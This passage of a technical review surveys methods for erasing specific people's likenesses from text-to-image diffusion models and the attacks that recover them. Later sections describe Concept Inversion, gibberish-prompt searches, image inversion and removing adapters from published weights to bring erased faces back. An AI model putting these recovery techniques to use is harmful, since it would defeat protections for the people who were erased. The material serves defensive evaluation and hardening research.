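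*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognition of the retained people falls as more people are erased. Its method finds the directions along which the model's internal features vary most across prompts about a person, then trains small adapters to make changes mainly along those directions. An adapter switches on only when the current features point strongly that way. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, recognition of the erased people was 1.5 percent after erasing 10 celebrities, 2.2 percent after 20 and 3.3 percent after 50. Recognition of retained people fell from 90.1 percent in the base model to 88.7, 86.9 and 83.0 percent. With MACE, it fell to 86.4, 83.8 and 78.6 percent.

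GRACE's lead over MACE with 50 people erased is 4.4 points, but two studies of MACE differ by more than that. Tian and colleagues' figure for retained people was 84.6 percent, six points above Gong and colleagues'. Studies also disagree about how much MACE affects ordinary pictures, as measured by the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its caption. Li and colleagues found that the score fell only from 31.3 to 30.2 with 100 people erased, while Gong and colleagues found a fall from 26.7 to 17.7 with 50. Differences in the set-up may explain this, and each team was comparing MACE with its own method. The safest conclusion is that retention gets worse as more people are erased.

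The methods also differ in where they store their changes, which the scores don't measure. MACE and ANT write their changes into the model's matrices. GRACE leaves the original weights frozen and attaches adapters, and Tian and colleagues insert a removable block into the text encoder. A company that runs its own service can use either kind. If it publishes the weights, however, a user can detach the adapters or the block and get the base model back, so in that case these newer, more precise methods offer no more protection than a prompt filter.

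### Why erasing one face damages others

A model draws one person using mostly the same features it uses for everyone else, such as skin, eyes and the proportions of a head. A name therefore triggers many features common to faces in general and relatively few specific to one individual. Names also overlap, as Li and colleagues illustrate with an erased actor and a retained musician who are both called John. *CRCE* (2025) points out that ESD's training target refers only to the concept to be removed, so nothing in it protects nearby concepts.

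Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to separate the two kinds of feature. They build on AdaVD, a method that acts during generation. AdaVD takes the value vector $v$ of each token in the prompt and removes the part that points in the same direction as the erased person's vector $t$. A gate applies the change only when the two vectors are similar. Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, replaces $t$ with another direction $d$:

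$$v'=v-\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d,\qquad d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

The rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts (usually six), $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to protect what those concepts have in common. Suppose the first number in each vector represents faces in general and the second represents the individual, and the erased person's vector is $(3,\,1)$. If the retained people vary only in the first number, the average square of that number is 9, and $\gamma$ is 1, then $d=(0.3,\,1)$, which mostly represents the individual. If both methods were applied in full to another person whose vector is $(3,\,0)$, AdaVD would cut the general part from 3 to 0.3, while CARE would leave about 2.75.

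Upman and colleagues erased three celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much the pictures of four others changed each time. They measured the change as the FID between pictures from the original and edited models, where zero means no change. Over the twelve comparisons, CARE's scores ranged from 3.3 to 6.9 and AdaVD's from 4.5 to 13.1, with CARE's lower than AdaVD's in eleven. Scores ranged from 41 to 67 for Ablating Concepts, 69 to 78 for MACE and 82 to 115 for negative prompts.

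A high FID doesn't necessarily mean that a person has become unrecognisable, since changes in pose or background also raise it. With MACE, most of the CLIP scores for the retained people hardly changed, so the pictures probably still roughly matched the prompts. The study used no face recogniser, so its figures can't be compared directly with the recognition rates for MACE and GRACE.

Its additional tests show a trade-off between erasing one person and preserving others. When the six retained concepts were too similar to the erased person, CARE protected some of the features that identified that person, which weakened the erasure. When $\gamma$ was very small, the pictures of other people hardly changed, but the target's CLIP score stayed near 30, almost as high as before any erasure.

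A harder test is to request an erased and a retained person in the same picture, because the model has to change one face and leave the other alone. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for ten methods and three erased celebrities. Averaged over the three, the detector recognised the retained person in 26 percent of pictures with ESD-u, 58 percent with UCE, 71 percent with MACE, 80 percent with AdaVD, 93 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion, and 95 percent with both GLoCE and the researchers' own NLCE. The last three methods, the best of the ten, all suppressed the target in at least 96 percent of pictures of each celebrity. The comparison leaves out the unmodified model, so we can't tell how often two named people would have come out correctly without any erasure.

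GLoCE and NLCE do well here because they find the part of the picture where the erased concept appears and change mainly that part. Safe Latent Diffusion's good result is more surprising, because it failed with a hundred people. A single steering term probably pushes away from one name far more effectively than from a hundred at once.

Erasing some concepts from a model can damage its ability to draw similar ones. When Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds with MACE, a classifier recognised only 1.5 percent of pictures of the remaining breeds. With UCE, it recognised 10.2 percent. With NLCE, it recognised 91.9 percent, but the erased breeds still appeared in 26.8 percent of pictures requested for them. GLoCE kept the figure for the other breeds at 78.3 percent, largely because it erased so little, and 78 percent of requests for an erased breed still succeeded. The damage might be less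 severe for people, since breeds may resemble each other more than celebrities do, and MACE can protect extra names. But a developer would have to supply suitable names, and could not list everyone whose face might be affected.

### An old test model

Most results on erasing identities come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. These include the tests of ANT, CARE and NLCE and those by Tian and colleagues. GRACE, published in September 2026, used the closely related version 1.5. Testing on the same model makes studies easier to compare, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a much simpler text encoder than current generators. Many newer models also process text and image tokens together, so the separate matrices that UCE and MACE rewrite don't exist in the same form.

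The training targets are easier to transfer. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss for flow matching that replaces noise estimates with velocities. How well such adaptations work on people remains an open question. Gong and colleagues tested six methods on newer image generators, but only for removing nudity. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD reduced the share of explicit pictures by 45 percent, MACE by 70 percent and GRACE by 75 percent. On FLUX.1-schnell, a more recent design, the reductions were 24, 48 and 58 percent. The other three methods also did worse on FLUX. Identities could behave differently, but these results give no reason to assume that figures from a 2022 model will hold for current ones.

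For video there is some direct evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, erased five public figures, one at a time, from two video generators, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on the generator's internal features, with a separate group of features for each person. During generation, it uses the active features to draw a mask $M_t$ around the person, and updates the mask at every step as the video takes shape. Inside the mask, it steers towards a safe alternative prompt $c'$:

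$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')\big]\odot M_t$$

Where the mask is zero, the estimate for the user's prompt is unchanged. Where the mask is one and $s$ is 1, the estimate for the safe prompt replaces it.

Before erasure, the GIPHY detector recognised the five people in about 63 percent of test cases on CogVideoX-5B and 67 percent on HunyuanVideo. Afterwards, it recognised the erased person in 8.0 and 19.2 percent of cases respectively, and the other four in 58.6 and 61.5 percent, a drop of only about five points. The HunyuanVideo erasure is much weaker than the best methods achieve on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the test involved only five people. Wang and colleagues describe their erasure as permanent, but it is a guidance term that the program applies during sampling, so a user who has the weights can leave it out.

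## Does an erased person return when described in ordinary words?

A user who accesses an erased model through its interface can no longer generate the person by name. A description may still work, depending on how far the erasure extends beyond the words it was trained on.

Most methods train on the name. ESD's training target, for example, doesn't cover prompts that mention only the person's office or best-known film. For UCE, it is possible to calculate how far the change spreads. If UCE protects every direction in the space of embeddings equally, its solution simplifies, and its effect on a description with embedding $q$ is

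$$W'q=Wq-\frac{e\cdot q}{\|e\|^2+\lambda}\,\big(We-Wg\big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the name and $g$ is the embedding of its replacement. The last bracket is the difference between what the name and the replacement produce. When $\lambda$ is small, the edit removes all of this difference from the name's output, but only a fraction of it from the description's, depending on how much the description's embedding overlaps with the name's. Suppose the name and the description both produce a face at strength 1, the replacement produces it at strength 0, and the embeddings of the name and the description have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.25. The edit then lowers the face's strength to 0 for the name and to 0.75 for the description. Real prompts contain many tokens and pass through many layers, so the numbers will differ, but the edit should still have little effect on a description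 whose embedding is far from the name's.

An erased artist's style can return even when the prompt doesn't name the artist. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) asked for a painting of a starry night after a method called SPM had erased Van Gogh's style, and the picture still came out in his style. *RealEra* (2024) calls this "concept residue" and also tests for it with five erased celebrities, mostly using prompts that mention a film role or a company.

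The usual tests of celebrity erasure would miss an erased person who returns when described in ordinary words. *SPEED* (2025) uses five templates for celebrities, all containing the name. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) also uses five templates per concept, adapted from the same line of tests. Of nine papers on erasure methods surveyed in *EMMA*, a benchmark for erased models, only three tested prompts that left out the name.

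### Eleven methods and four people

Fuchi and Takagi built EraseEval to test for this kind of failure. They erased 18 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with each of eleven methods. The concepts were six objects, four artistic styles, four characters or logos, and four celebrities (three politicians and an actress).

The researchers asked GPT-4o to write indirect prompts that referred to a concept without naming it. The base model generated an image from each prompt, and a smaller language model checked whether the concept appeared. If it didn't, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times. The researchers wrote four of the prompt sets by hand and took the prompts for three of the four celebrities from ImplicitBench, so GPT-4o produced the prompts for only one person.

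EraseEval's second metric, $M_2$, scores the response to an indirect prompt $p$:

$$M_2=\lambda\cos\big(\mathrm{IE}(f(p)),\,\mathrm{IE}(f_C(p))\big)$$

The base model's image is $f(p)$, the erased model's image is $f_C(p)$, and IE is an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers. The switch $\lambda$ is 0 if a captioning model and a separate yes-or-no check both find the erased concept in the erased model's image, and 1 otherwise. A high score should therefore mean that the concept is gone and the rest of the picture is unchanged.

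The table gives the scores for the celebrities. The last two columns separate one very famous politician from the other three people.

| Method | All four people | Very famous politician | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LocoEdit | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| EAP | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| MACE | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Receler | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
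| UCE | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ESD | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| SalUn | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| SDD | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

When prompts described the politician instead of naming him, three of the eleven methods failed almost completely, while the other eight showed no sign of failure. The three averaged 0.02 or less. Celebrity images in which the judges missed the target mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so an average that low means the judges recognised him in about 95 percent of images or more. When prompts contained his name, the same three models scored 0.97 on a similar metric that compares captions, so they had learned not to draw him when he was named.

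The methods did worse on styles and objects than on people and characters. Averaged over the eleven methods, $M_2$ was 0.60 for celebrities, 0.58 for characters and logos, 0.45 for objects and 0.29 for styles. Nine of the eleven scored below 0.02 for Van Gogh, although all of them had suppressed his style when the prompt named him. Nine also scored close to zero for dogs, but most of those had trouble suppressing dogs even when the prompt contained the word "dog".

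### Can the metric tell whether a face has gone?

$M_2$ compares whole images, so it is a poor guide to what happened to the face. If an erasure has no effect and the model returns exactly the base model's picture, it still scores a perfect 1 when the judges fail to recognise the person. A model that draws a convincing stranger in a different pose scores lower. EraseEval's tables have no row for the base model, which would have shown how often the judges fail to recognise the person in its pictures.

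The averages also combine different kinds of failure. SDD and Ablating Concepts have similar scores for celebrities, at 0.48 and 0.52. Ablating Concepts scored low because one person, the politician, kept reappearing in its images. The politician never reappeared to the same extent with SDD, but SDD damaged the model so badly that its pictures of ordinary scenes hardly matched their captions.

The judges may also have been unable to recognise most celebrities. The captioning model was instructed to describe objects, styles and positions, so it could describe a woman in a red coat without saying who she was and still follow its instructions. The score dropped to zero only if both judges found the person. With named prompts, every method scored at least 0.92 for every celebrity, so the judges cannot both have found the person in even one image out of ten. In the tests for *EMMA*, however, the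 GIPHY detector still recognised celebrities in 29 percent of images after Ablating Concepts had erased them, and in 78 percent after Forget-Me-Not. The set-ups differ, since Forget-Me-Not ran on another version of Stable Diffusion and EraseEval's named prompts asked for fantastical scenes, where a face may be harder to recognise. I would still expect at least some detections if the judges worked well on faces.

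The zeros in the table are much more informative than the high scores. The judges can evidently recognise the famous politician, and three methods failed on him. For the other three people, the results could mean that the erasure worked or that the judges didn't know them.

### Fifty people who were hard to describe in the first place

*EMMA* covers more people and uses a proper celebrity detector. Its researchers chose 50 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could draw reliably by name. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each, based on distinctive traits, career highlights and cultural impact. The researchers generated 30 images per prompt, or 7,500 per model for the long descriptions alone.

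The table shows how often a classifier found the target in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after erasure. "Described" refers to the long descriptions.

| Model | Celebrities: named | Celebrities: described | Objects: named | Objects: described | Styles: named | Styles: described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.7% | 7.5% | 94.3% | 76.8% | 67.8% | 10.9% |
| Ablating Concepts | 29.0% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 78.8% | 13.6% | 8.7% |
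| ESD | 3.2% | 2.1% | 10.3% | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| UCE | 0.3% | 0.3% | 17.4% | 26.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| MACE | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 29.5% | 3.6% | 6.9% |

The base model produced the described celebrity in only 7.5 percent of images, and in 4.0 percent with the short descriptions. As the researchers point out, any erased model therefore scores well by default. The descriptions were clear enough, at least for human readers. Four native English speakers read descriptions of ten of the celebrities and picked the right name from five choices 93 percent of the time.

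This result complicates the idea that describing someone's career reproduces their face more easily than describing their features. These descriptions were largely about careers, yet they rarely worked, whereas Yang and colleagues reported high success rates with similar ones on newer generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be worse at matching a description to a person. The celebrities were also mostly entertainers, and some descriptions contained little that could be drawn. For example, one long description of a comedian focuses on how he listens and the social commentary in his jokes.

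Faces seem to be somewhat easier to suppress than objects or styles, even after allowing for how rarely the base model produced them. With MACE, described celebrities still appeared at about 32 percent of the base model's rate, compared with 38 percent for objects and 63 percent for styles. For UCE, the figures were 4, 34 and 55 percent. ESD also did relatively better on celebrities than on the other two.

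One plausible reason is that a likeness depends on small details, such as the exact shape of the eyes. An edit that only weakens the link between a description and a face may change these details enough to break the likeness, while the same weakening leaves a recognisable cat, even if its ears are slightly wrong. The gap may also be wider because images without a face count as erased.

The results for Ablating Concepts show that these small percentages are weak evidence. After Ablating Concepts erased the celebrities, the rate at which the detector recognised them from descriptions rose from 7.5 to 10.8 percent. Forget-Me-Not had the same effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the rate rose from 9.9 to 13.9 percent. It is hard to see why erasure would make a model better at understanding descriptions. Perhaps the retrained models drew more close-up faces, which were easier for the detector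 to recognise.

### Does a richer sentence bring back the name?

An easier test is to keep the name and write the rest of the prompt in another language. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) does this for ten erased celebrities in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, where their names are spelled the same as in English. The average score fell from 0.686 for the base model to 0.001 with UCE, 0.002 with MACE, 0.071 with ESD and 0.128 with Ablating Concepts, whose scores for individual people ranged from 0.002 to 0.444. These numbers only make sense if lower scores mean stronger erasure, although the caption describes higher scores as better.

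In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts more systematically. They erased ten celebrities at once and tested each model on 2,000 images at eight levels of prompt complexity. The simplest prompts contain little more than the name. Later levels add an action, then other people and objects, then a full scene, and the last three ask for a close-up, a half-body or a full-body picture. A vision-language model compared each image with a reference picture and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 100. A score of 25 for a set of images could mean that a quarter were unmistakable or that all bore a faint resemblance.

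ESD and two later methods, AP and AGE, did best on the simplest prompts, which resemble their training prompts, and worse on richer ones. In tests on five erased objects, ESD kept the object out of a classifier's top five guesses in 93.4 percent of images made from the simplest prompts, but in only 64.4 percent once the prompt added some context. The rate recovered to 72.2 percent on the richest prompts. UCE showed no such decline, and its rate rose from 86.4 percent on the simplest prompts to 93.4 percent on the richest.

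The proposed remedy is to train on varied sentences in pairs. If $c_e$ is the name, $c_a$ its replacement and $c$ some context, the training loss becomes

$$\left\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c+c_a)\right\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the base model and $\theta'$ the one in training. For Mario, the model might learn to treat "Mario waving" as "a character waving". Because the waving appears on both sides, the training has no reason to remove it. The pairing matters. When the researchers added varied sentences to ESD without matching the replacement, erasure of the five objects improved, but the share of other objects that appeared in the classifier's top five fell from 63 to 48 percent. With matched pairs it rose to 91 percent.

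UCE works on embeddings, so it needs a different version, which mixes a tiny amount of related embeddings, such as that of "a man", into the name's embedding.

The table compares training on the name alone with training on varied prompts. The scores measure resemblance, so they should be low for the erased celebrities and Mario, and high for the retained celebrities. In the last two columns, the prompt describes Mario without naming him.

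| Method | Erased celebrities: name only | Erased: varied | Retained celebrities: name only | Retained: varied | Mario described: name only | Mario described: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

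Varied training reduced the resemblance to the erased celebrities for all five methods and roughly halved the score for three of them. It also helped AP and ESD retain other people. For UCE, it isn't clear that the related words caused the improvement, because mixing in random noise instead gave almost the same erasure (2.9) and better retention (37.0).

However, every celebrity prompt in this study contains the name, so these gains don't show how well the methods block descriptions. Only the Mario test leaves the name out. The researchers ran a single description of his looks and his game world 200 times. UCE and ESD, which had scored below 10 when the prompt was just Mario's name, failed badly on the description. Varied training made the result worse for three of the five methods. This makes sense, because the varied training prompts all contained the name too, so they taught the model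 to ignore "Mario" in many kinds of sentence but not to ignore a description of him without the name.

Results on Mario also don't predict results on people. ACE was by far the best method against the description of Mario and the worst on the ten celebrities, though erasing ten people at once is also harder than erasing one character.

### How much is known about people

Ordinary descriptions rarely brought back most of the celebrities tested, but they had rarely produced those people in the base model either. The clearest example of someone the base model could draw from a description is the famous politician in EraseEval, and three of eleven erasure methods failed to prevent this. One case isn't enough to tell how common such failures are. They are most likely for people closely associated with an office or role, who may also be the people most worth protecting.

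A better test would select people as *EMMA* does and prompts as EraseEval does. Researchers would keep only descriptions that produce a recognisable face in the base model, then report each person's recognition rate before and after erasure. A list of fifty celebrities might shrink to ten, but a low rate after erasure for those ten would be evidence that ordinary descriptions don't bring them back.

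Such a test becomes more necessary as generators get better at understanding text, because a description that an older base model would have misunderstood may now produce the erased person. The newest studies don't meet this need. *GEM* (2026) tests the erasure of celebrities from FLUX, but with only two people. Zheng and colleagues trained their method on one form of prompt and tested it on others that differed in wording and structure, using both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer generator Z-Image. On Z-Image, where the erased concept was cats rather than a person, their method suppressed the concept better than any method they compared it with.

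## Can computed inputs recover an erased person, and can erasure be hardened against them?

A person can try a few hundred descriptions by hand, but with access to the model's weights, they can have a program search for an input that brings the erased face back. The input doesn't have to make sense to a reader. In 2023, Pham and colleagues introduced Concept Inversion, the best-known recovery attack of this kind, and used it to recover two erased actors from all seven erasure methods they tested.

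### Computing a new word

Concept Inversion adapts Textual Inversion, a technique that teaches a generator a new word from a few example pictures. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights until its noise estimates are accurate. Textual Inversion leaves the weights alone and adjusts the embedding of an invented word instead. Concept Inversion does the same with an erased model and pictures of the erased person:

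$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,v)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the erased model's weights, $z_t$ for a noisy version of an example picture, and $\epsilon$ for the noise in it. The embedding $v_*$ is the one that best helps the erased model reconstruct the examples, and it then replaces the person's name in a prompt.

UCE is the simplest case for seeing why such an embedding can exist. It replaces a matrix $W$ with an edited matrix $W'$, so that the name's embedding $e$ no longer produces the person. But there may be another embedding $v$ for which

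$$W'v=We$$

That embedding gives the rest of the model exactly what the name used to supply. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the edited row $(0,\,1.25)$ gives 0 for the erased name, $(1,\,0)$, but 1 for $(0,\,0.8)$. UCE edits many matrices at once, so usually no embedding satisfies all the equations exactly, and the search has to find one that satisfies them approximately.

Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which erasure method the developer used. This knowledge mattered against negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steer the sampling. The standard search failed against both, but it worked once the researchers included the steering in the objective to find an embedding that cancels it. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest to defeat, but it can also change the whole content of a picture.

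For the test on people, the researchers erased each actor from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated 500 images with the actor's name and 500 with the computed embedding. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the right actor, averaged over the two actors.

| Method | Name, after erasure | Computed embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| ESD | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 62.3% |
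| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 5.0% | 72.3% |
| Negative prompt | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Average | 8.2% | 65.6% |

The base model's rate was 90.9 percent. After erasure, the average across the seven methods was 8.2 percent, mostly because the negative prompt had a much higher rate than the other six, which averaged about 2 percent. Pham and colleagues report an average of 67.13 percent after recovery, but the figures in their table average 65.6 percent.

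A method's success at suppressing the name poorly predicted how well it withstood the attack. Ablating Concepts held the actors to 1.9 percent when prompts named them, but the computed embeddings brought them back at 84 percent of the base model's rate. The ranking of the methods is less certain than 500 images might suggest, because all 500 come from the same embedding. The whole table is based on 14 embeddings, and repeating the search could have found better or worse ones.

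The same attack on ten kinds of object raised the average recognition rate from 9.9 to 57.9 percent. It did not recover every object from every method, so Pham and colleagues' conclusion that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong for individual objects. After Forget-Me-Not had erased churches, the classifier recognised a church in none of the 500 images made with the computed embedding, although the attack on the same method brought parachutes back in 93 percent of images. The model may have lost the ability to draw churches, or the search for an embedding may have got stuck.

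Pham and colleagues also found that embeddings computed on erased models produced Van Gogh's style in the base model. They take this as evidence that the erasure methods act like input filters, which move a concept to a new embedding without removing it. However, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) found in *SuMa* that when they edited only the cross-attention layers, the computed embedding produced the target in the erased model but not in the base model. The equation above allows for this, since an embedding that produces the target with $W'$ may produce something else with $W$. In the small example, $(0,\,0.8)$ gives 1 with the edited row but only 0.4 with the original one.

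### Searching among real words

A user can't type a computed embedding into a text box, so other recovery attacks search for a prompt made of tokens the text encoder already has. The result is often gibberish, because the search selects prompts for their effect on the model rather than their grammar, but anyone can copy and paste it.

Three of these attacks appear in many of the tests, and they differ in what the attacker needs. Prompting4Debugging searches for words that make the erased model's noise estimates match those the base model makes for the real name, so it requires access to the internals of both models. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't require the base model, because it searches for words that help the erased model remove noise from an example picture. Concept Inversion has the same goal but isn't limited to existing tokens.

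Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts using a text encoder, without the image generator. It compares the encodings of prompts with and without a concept to work out what the concept adds, then looks for words whose encoding contains that addition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the search as a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them over many rounds. The opponent needs a suitable text encoder, but many are public. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) accordingly groups Ring-A-Bell with the attacks that only require sending requests to the target model, and Concept Inversion with those that use the model's internals.

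The difference in access had a large effect in *VisualErase*, which reports results for these attacks on a singer whom ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk each recovered the singer in 98 percent of cases. Ring-A-Bell did so in 12 percent, less often than typing the singer's name, which worked in 38 percent. Even on the base model, Ring-A-Bell produced the singer in only 56 percent of cases. A user with interface access would therefore have gained little from Ring-A-Bell, though one singer is a small sample.

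In the same test, Concept Inversion succeeded in 76 percent of cases, fewer than the two word searches with access to the weights, even though its input can be any list of numbers. Part of the gap probably comes from how success is counted. UnlearnDiffAtk usually adjusts its prompt separately for each test image and stops once a detector finds the target. Concept Inversion computes one embedding and generates every image from it, so its 76 percent chance per image isn't directly comparable with a 98 percent success rate after repeated adjustments.

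### Words, embeddings and pictures on the same models

The computed input can also be noise made from a picture. Inversion runs the denoising steps backwards to turn a picture into the noise from which the model would recreate it. Image editors use inversion to change part of a photograph while keeping the rest.

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared words, embeddings and inverted pictures on the same erased models. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday concepts, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the three methods, only Receler includes computed prompts in its training. They then used an object detector to check whether the erased concept appeared. For the inverted pictures in the table, the text prompt was empty.

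| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept named in the prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Words from Ring-A-Bell | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding computed on the base model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding computed on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture inverted with the base model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

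Receler's training protected it against Ring-A-Bell, the kind of attack that the training resembles. Ring-A-Bell more than doubled the rate for ESD and doubled it for UCE, but did not change it for Receler. But embeddings computed on the erased model raised Receler's rate from 15 to 56 percent, and inverted pictures raised it to 94 percent, about the same as for the methods without such training.

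An embedding was much more effective when the researchers computed it on the erased model. This fits the idea that erasure moves a concept to a new embedding, which a search on the base model wouldn't be expected to find. Weng and colleagues call the tests with the base model "black-box" because the opponent can't see the erased model's weights. But the opponent still has to feed an embedding or prepared noise into the erased model, which an ordinary text box doesn't allow. Of the attacks in the table, only Ring-A-Bell could be used by someone with only interface access.

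These figures are for everyday objects and probably overstate how easily an erased person could be recovered, because any cat counts as a success for the concept "cat", while a recovered face has to match one individual. The results for inverted pictures should also be interpreted cautiously, because the starting noise already contains information about the picture the attacker supplied.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence that acts during generation. It uses cross-attention to find the part of the half-formed picture that matches the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest test, which used pictures inverted on the erased model, the defence lowered the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 percent for Receler.

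### Attack, repair, repeat

If a search can find the inputs that still work, a developer can run the search first and erase those inputs too. This is the idea behind adversarial training for erasure. With $\theta_k$ for the weights after $k$ rounds, one version of the loop is

$$v_k=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta_k}(z_t,t,v)\right\|^2\right],\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\mathrm{Erase}(\theta_k,\,v_k)$$

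The left-hand side is the attack and the right-hand side is the repair. The methods differ mainly in which attack they run and how they combine the repairs.

RECE (2024) builds on UCE. It calculates an embedding that nearly satisfies $W'v=We$, edits the matrices again to neutralise that embedding, and repeats. Both steps are direct calculations, so the process takes little time.

*R.A.C.E* (2024), a different method despite the similar name, adds a search for harmful inputs to ESD's training. Existing attacks needed too much computing to run repeatedly during training, so it uses a faster one. AdvUnlearn follows the same approach, but it modifies the text encoder and adds a loss that protects the model's other abilities.

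STEREO searches for new embeddings, as Concept Inversion does. It attacks and repairs the model several times and collects the embeddings it finds. It then returns to the original model and erases them all together.

Nguyen and colleagues studied why erasing several embeddings together helps. They ran Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for five concepts and kept many embeddings from each run, all of which produced the concept. Embeddings from the same run had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 1.0, and erasing any one of them disabled the others. A new search on the erased model then found another working embedding, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the earlier ones. This suggests that embeddings in several different directions can produce the same concept, and that erasing one disables only those close to it.

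To test this, they measured how close a newly found embedding $x$ was to all combinations of those already collected:

$$c=\cos\left(x,\;S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}x\right)$$

The columns of $S$ are the collected embeddings, and the second argument is the combination of them nearest to $x$. With three or more collected embeddings, the average of $c$ rose above 0.6, the level at which erasing one embedding had disabled its neighbours. Concept Inversion succeeded in 85.3 percent of cases after the researchers erased two embeddings, but in only 3.2 percent after they erased three. Three may not be enough for other concepts or other erasure methods, but the result explains why a single round of repair often achieves little.

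Nguyen and colleagues then compared several methods, including their own, SuMa, on three celebrities. The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID again measures the quality of pictures made from ordinary captions, and lower is better.

| Method | Concept Inversion succeeds | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 91% | 86% | 17.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 87% | 79% | 18.2 |
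| MACE | 89% | 65% | 16.7 |
| RACE | 78% | 47% | 24.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 77% | 52% | 17.5 |
| STEREO | 2% | 3% | 26.3 |
| SuMa | 9% | 18% | 17.9 |

MACE was among the best methods at erasing a hundred people by name, but it gave almost no protection against Concept Inversion. RACE and AdvUnlearn gave little more protection, and the word search they were designed to resist still succeeded about half the time. They had done much better on other concepts, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 3 to 6 percent of cases for Van Gogh's style and for three well-known characters. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine detail of faces.

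SuMa uses the same collected embeddings as STEREO but maps the finished ones onto those from early in the search. The early embeddings still represent something general, such as a cat when the target is the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. This mapping requires a smaller change to the model than pushing the concept away. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that the early embeddings sometimes turn into the target so quickly that the two are too close for the erasure to work.

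### Making the encoder unable to tell two prompts apart

TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, retrains the text encoder so that a prompt about the erased person and a comparable prompt about nobody in particular get similar representations. It doesn't search for attacks during training. A language model wrote ten prompts about each of ten celebrities, and five harmless versions, or anchors, of each prompt.

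A small second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell the representations apart. The text encoder $\tau$ learns to defeat it:

$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log D(\tau(p_c))\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\big(1-D(\tau(p_a))\big)\right],\qquad \min_\tau\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log D(\tau(p_c))\right]$$

Here $p_c$ is a prompt about the erased person and $p_a$ is an anchor. Another loss keeps the anchors' representations close to those of the original encoder, so that ordinary prompts still work.

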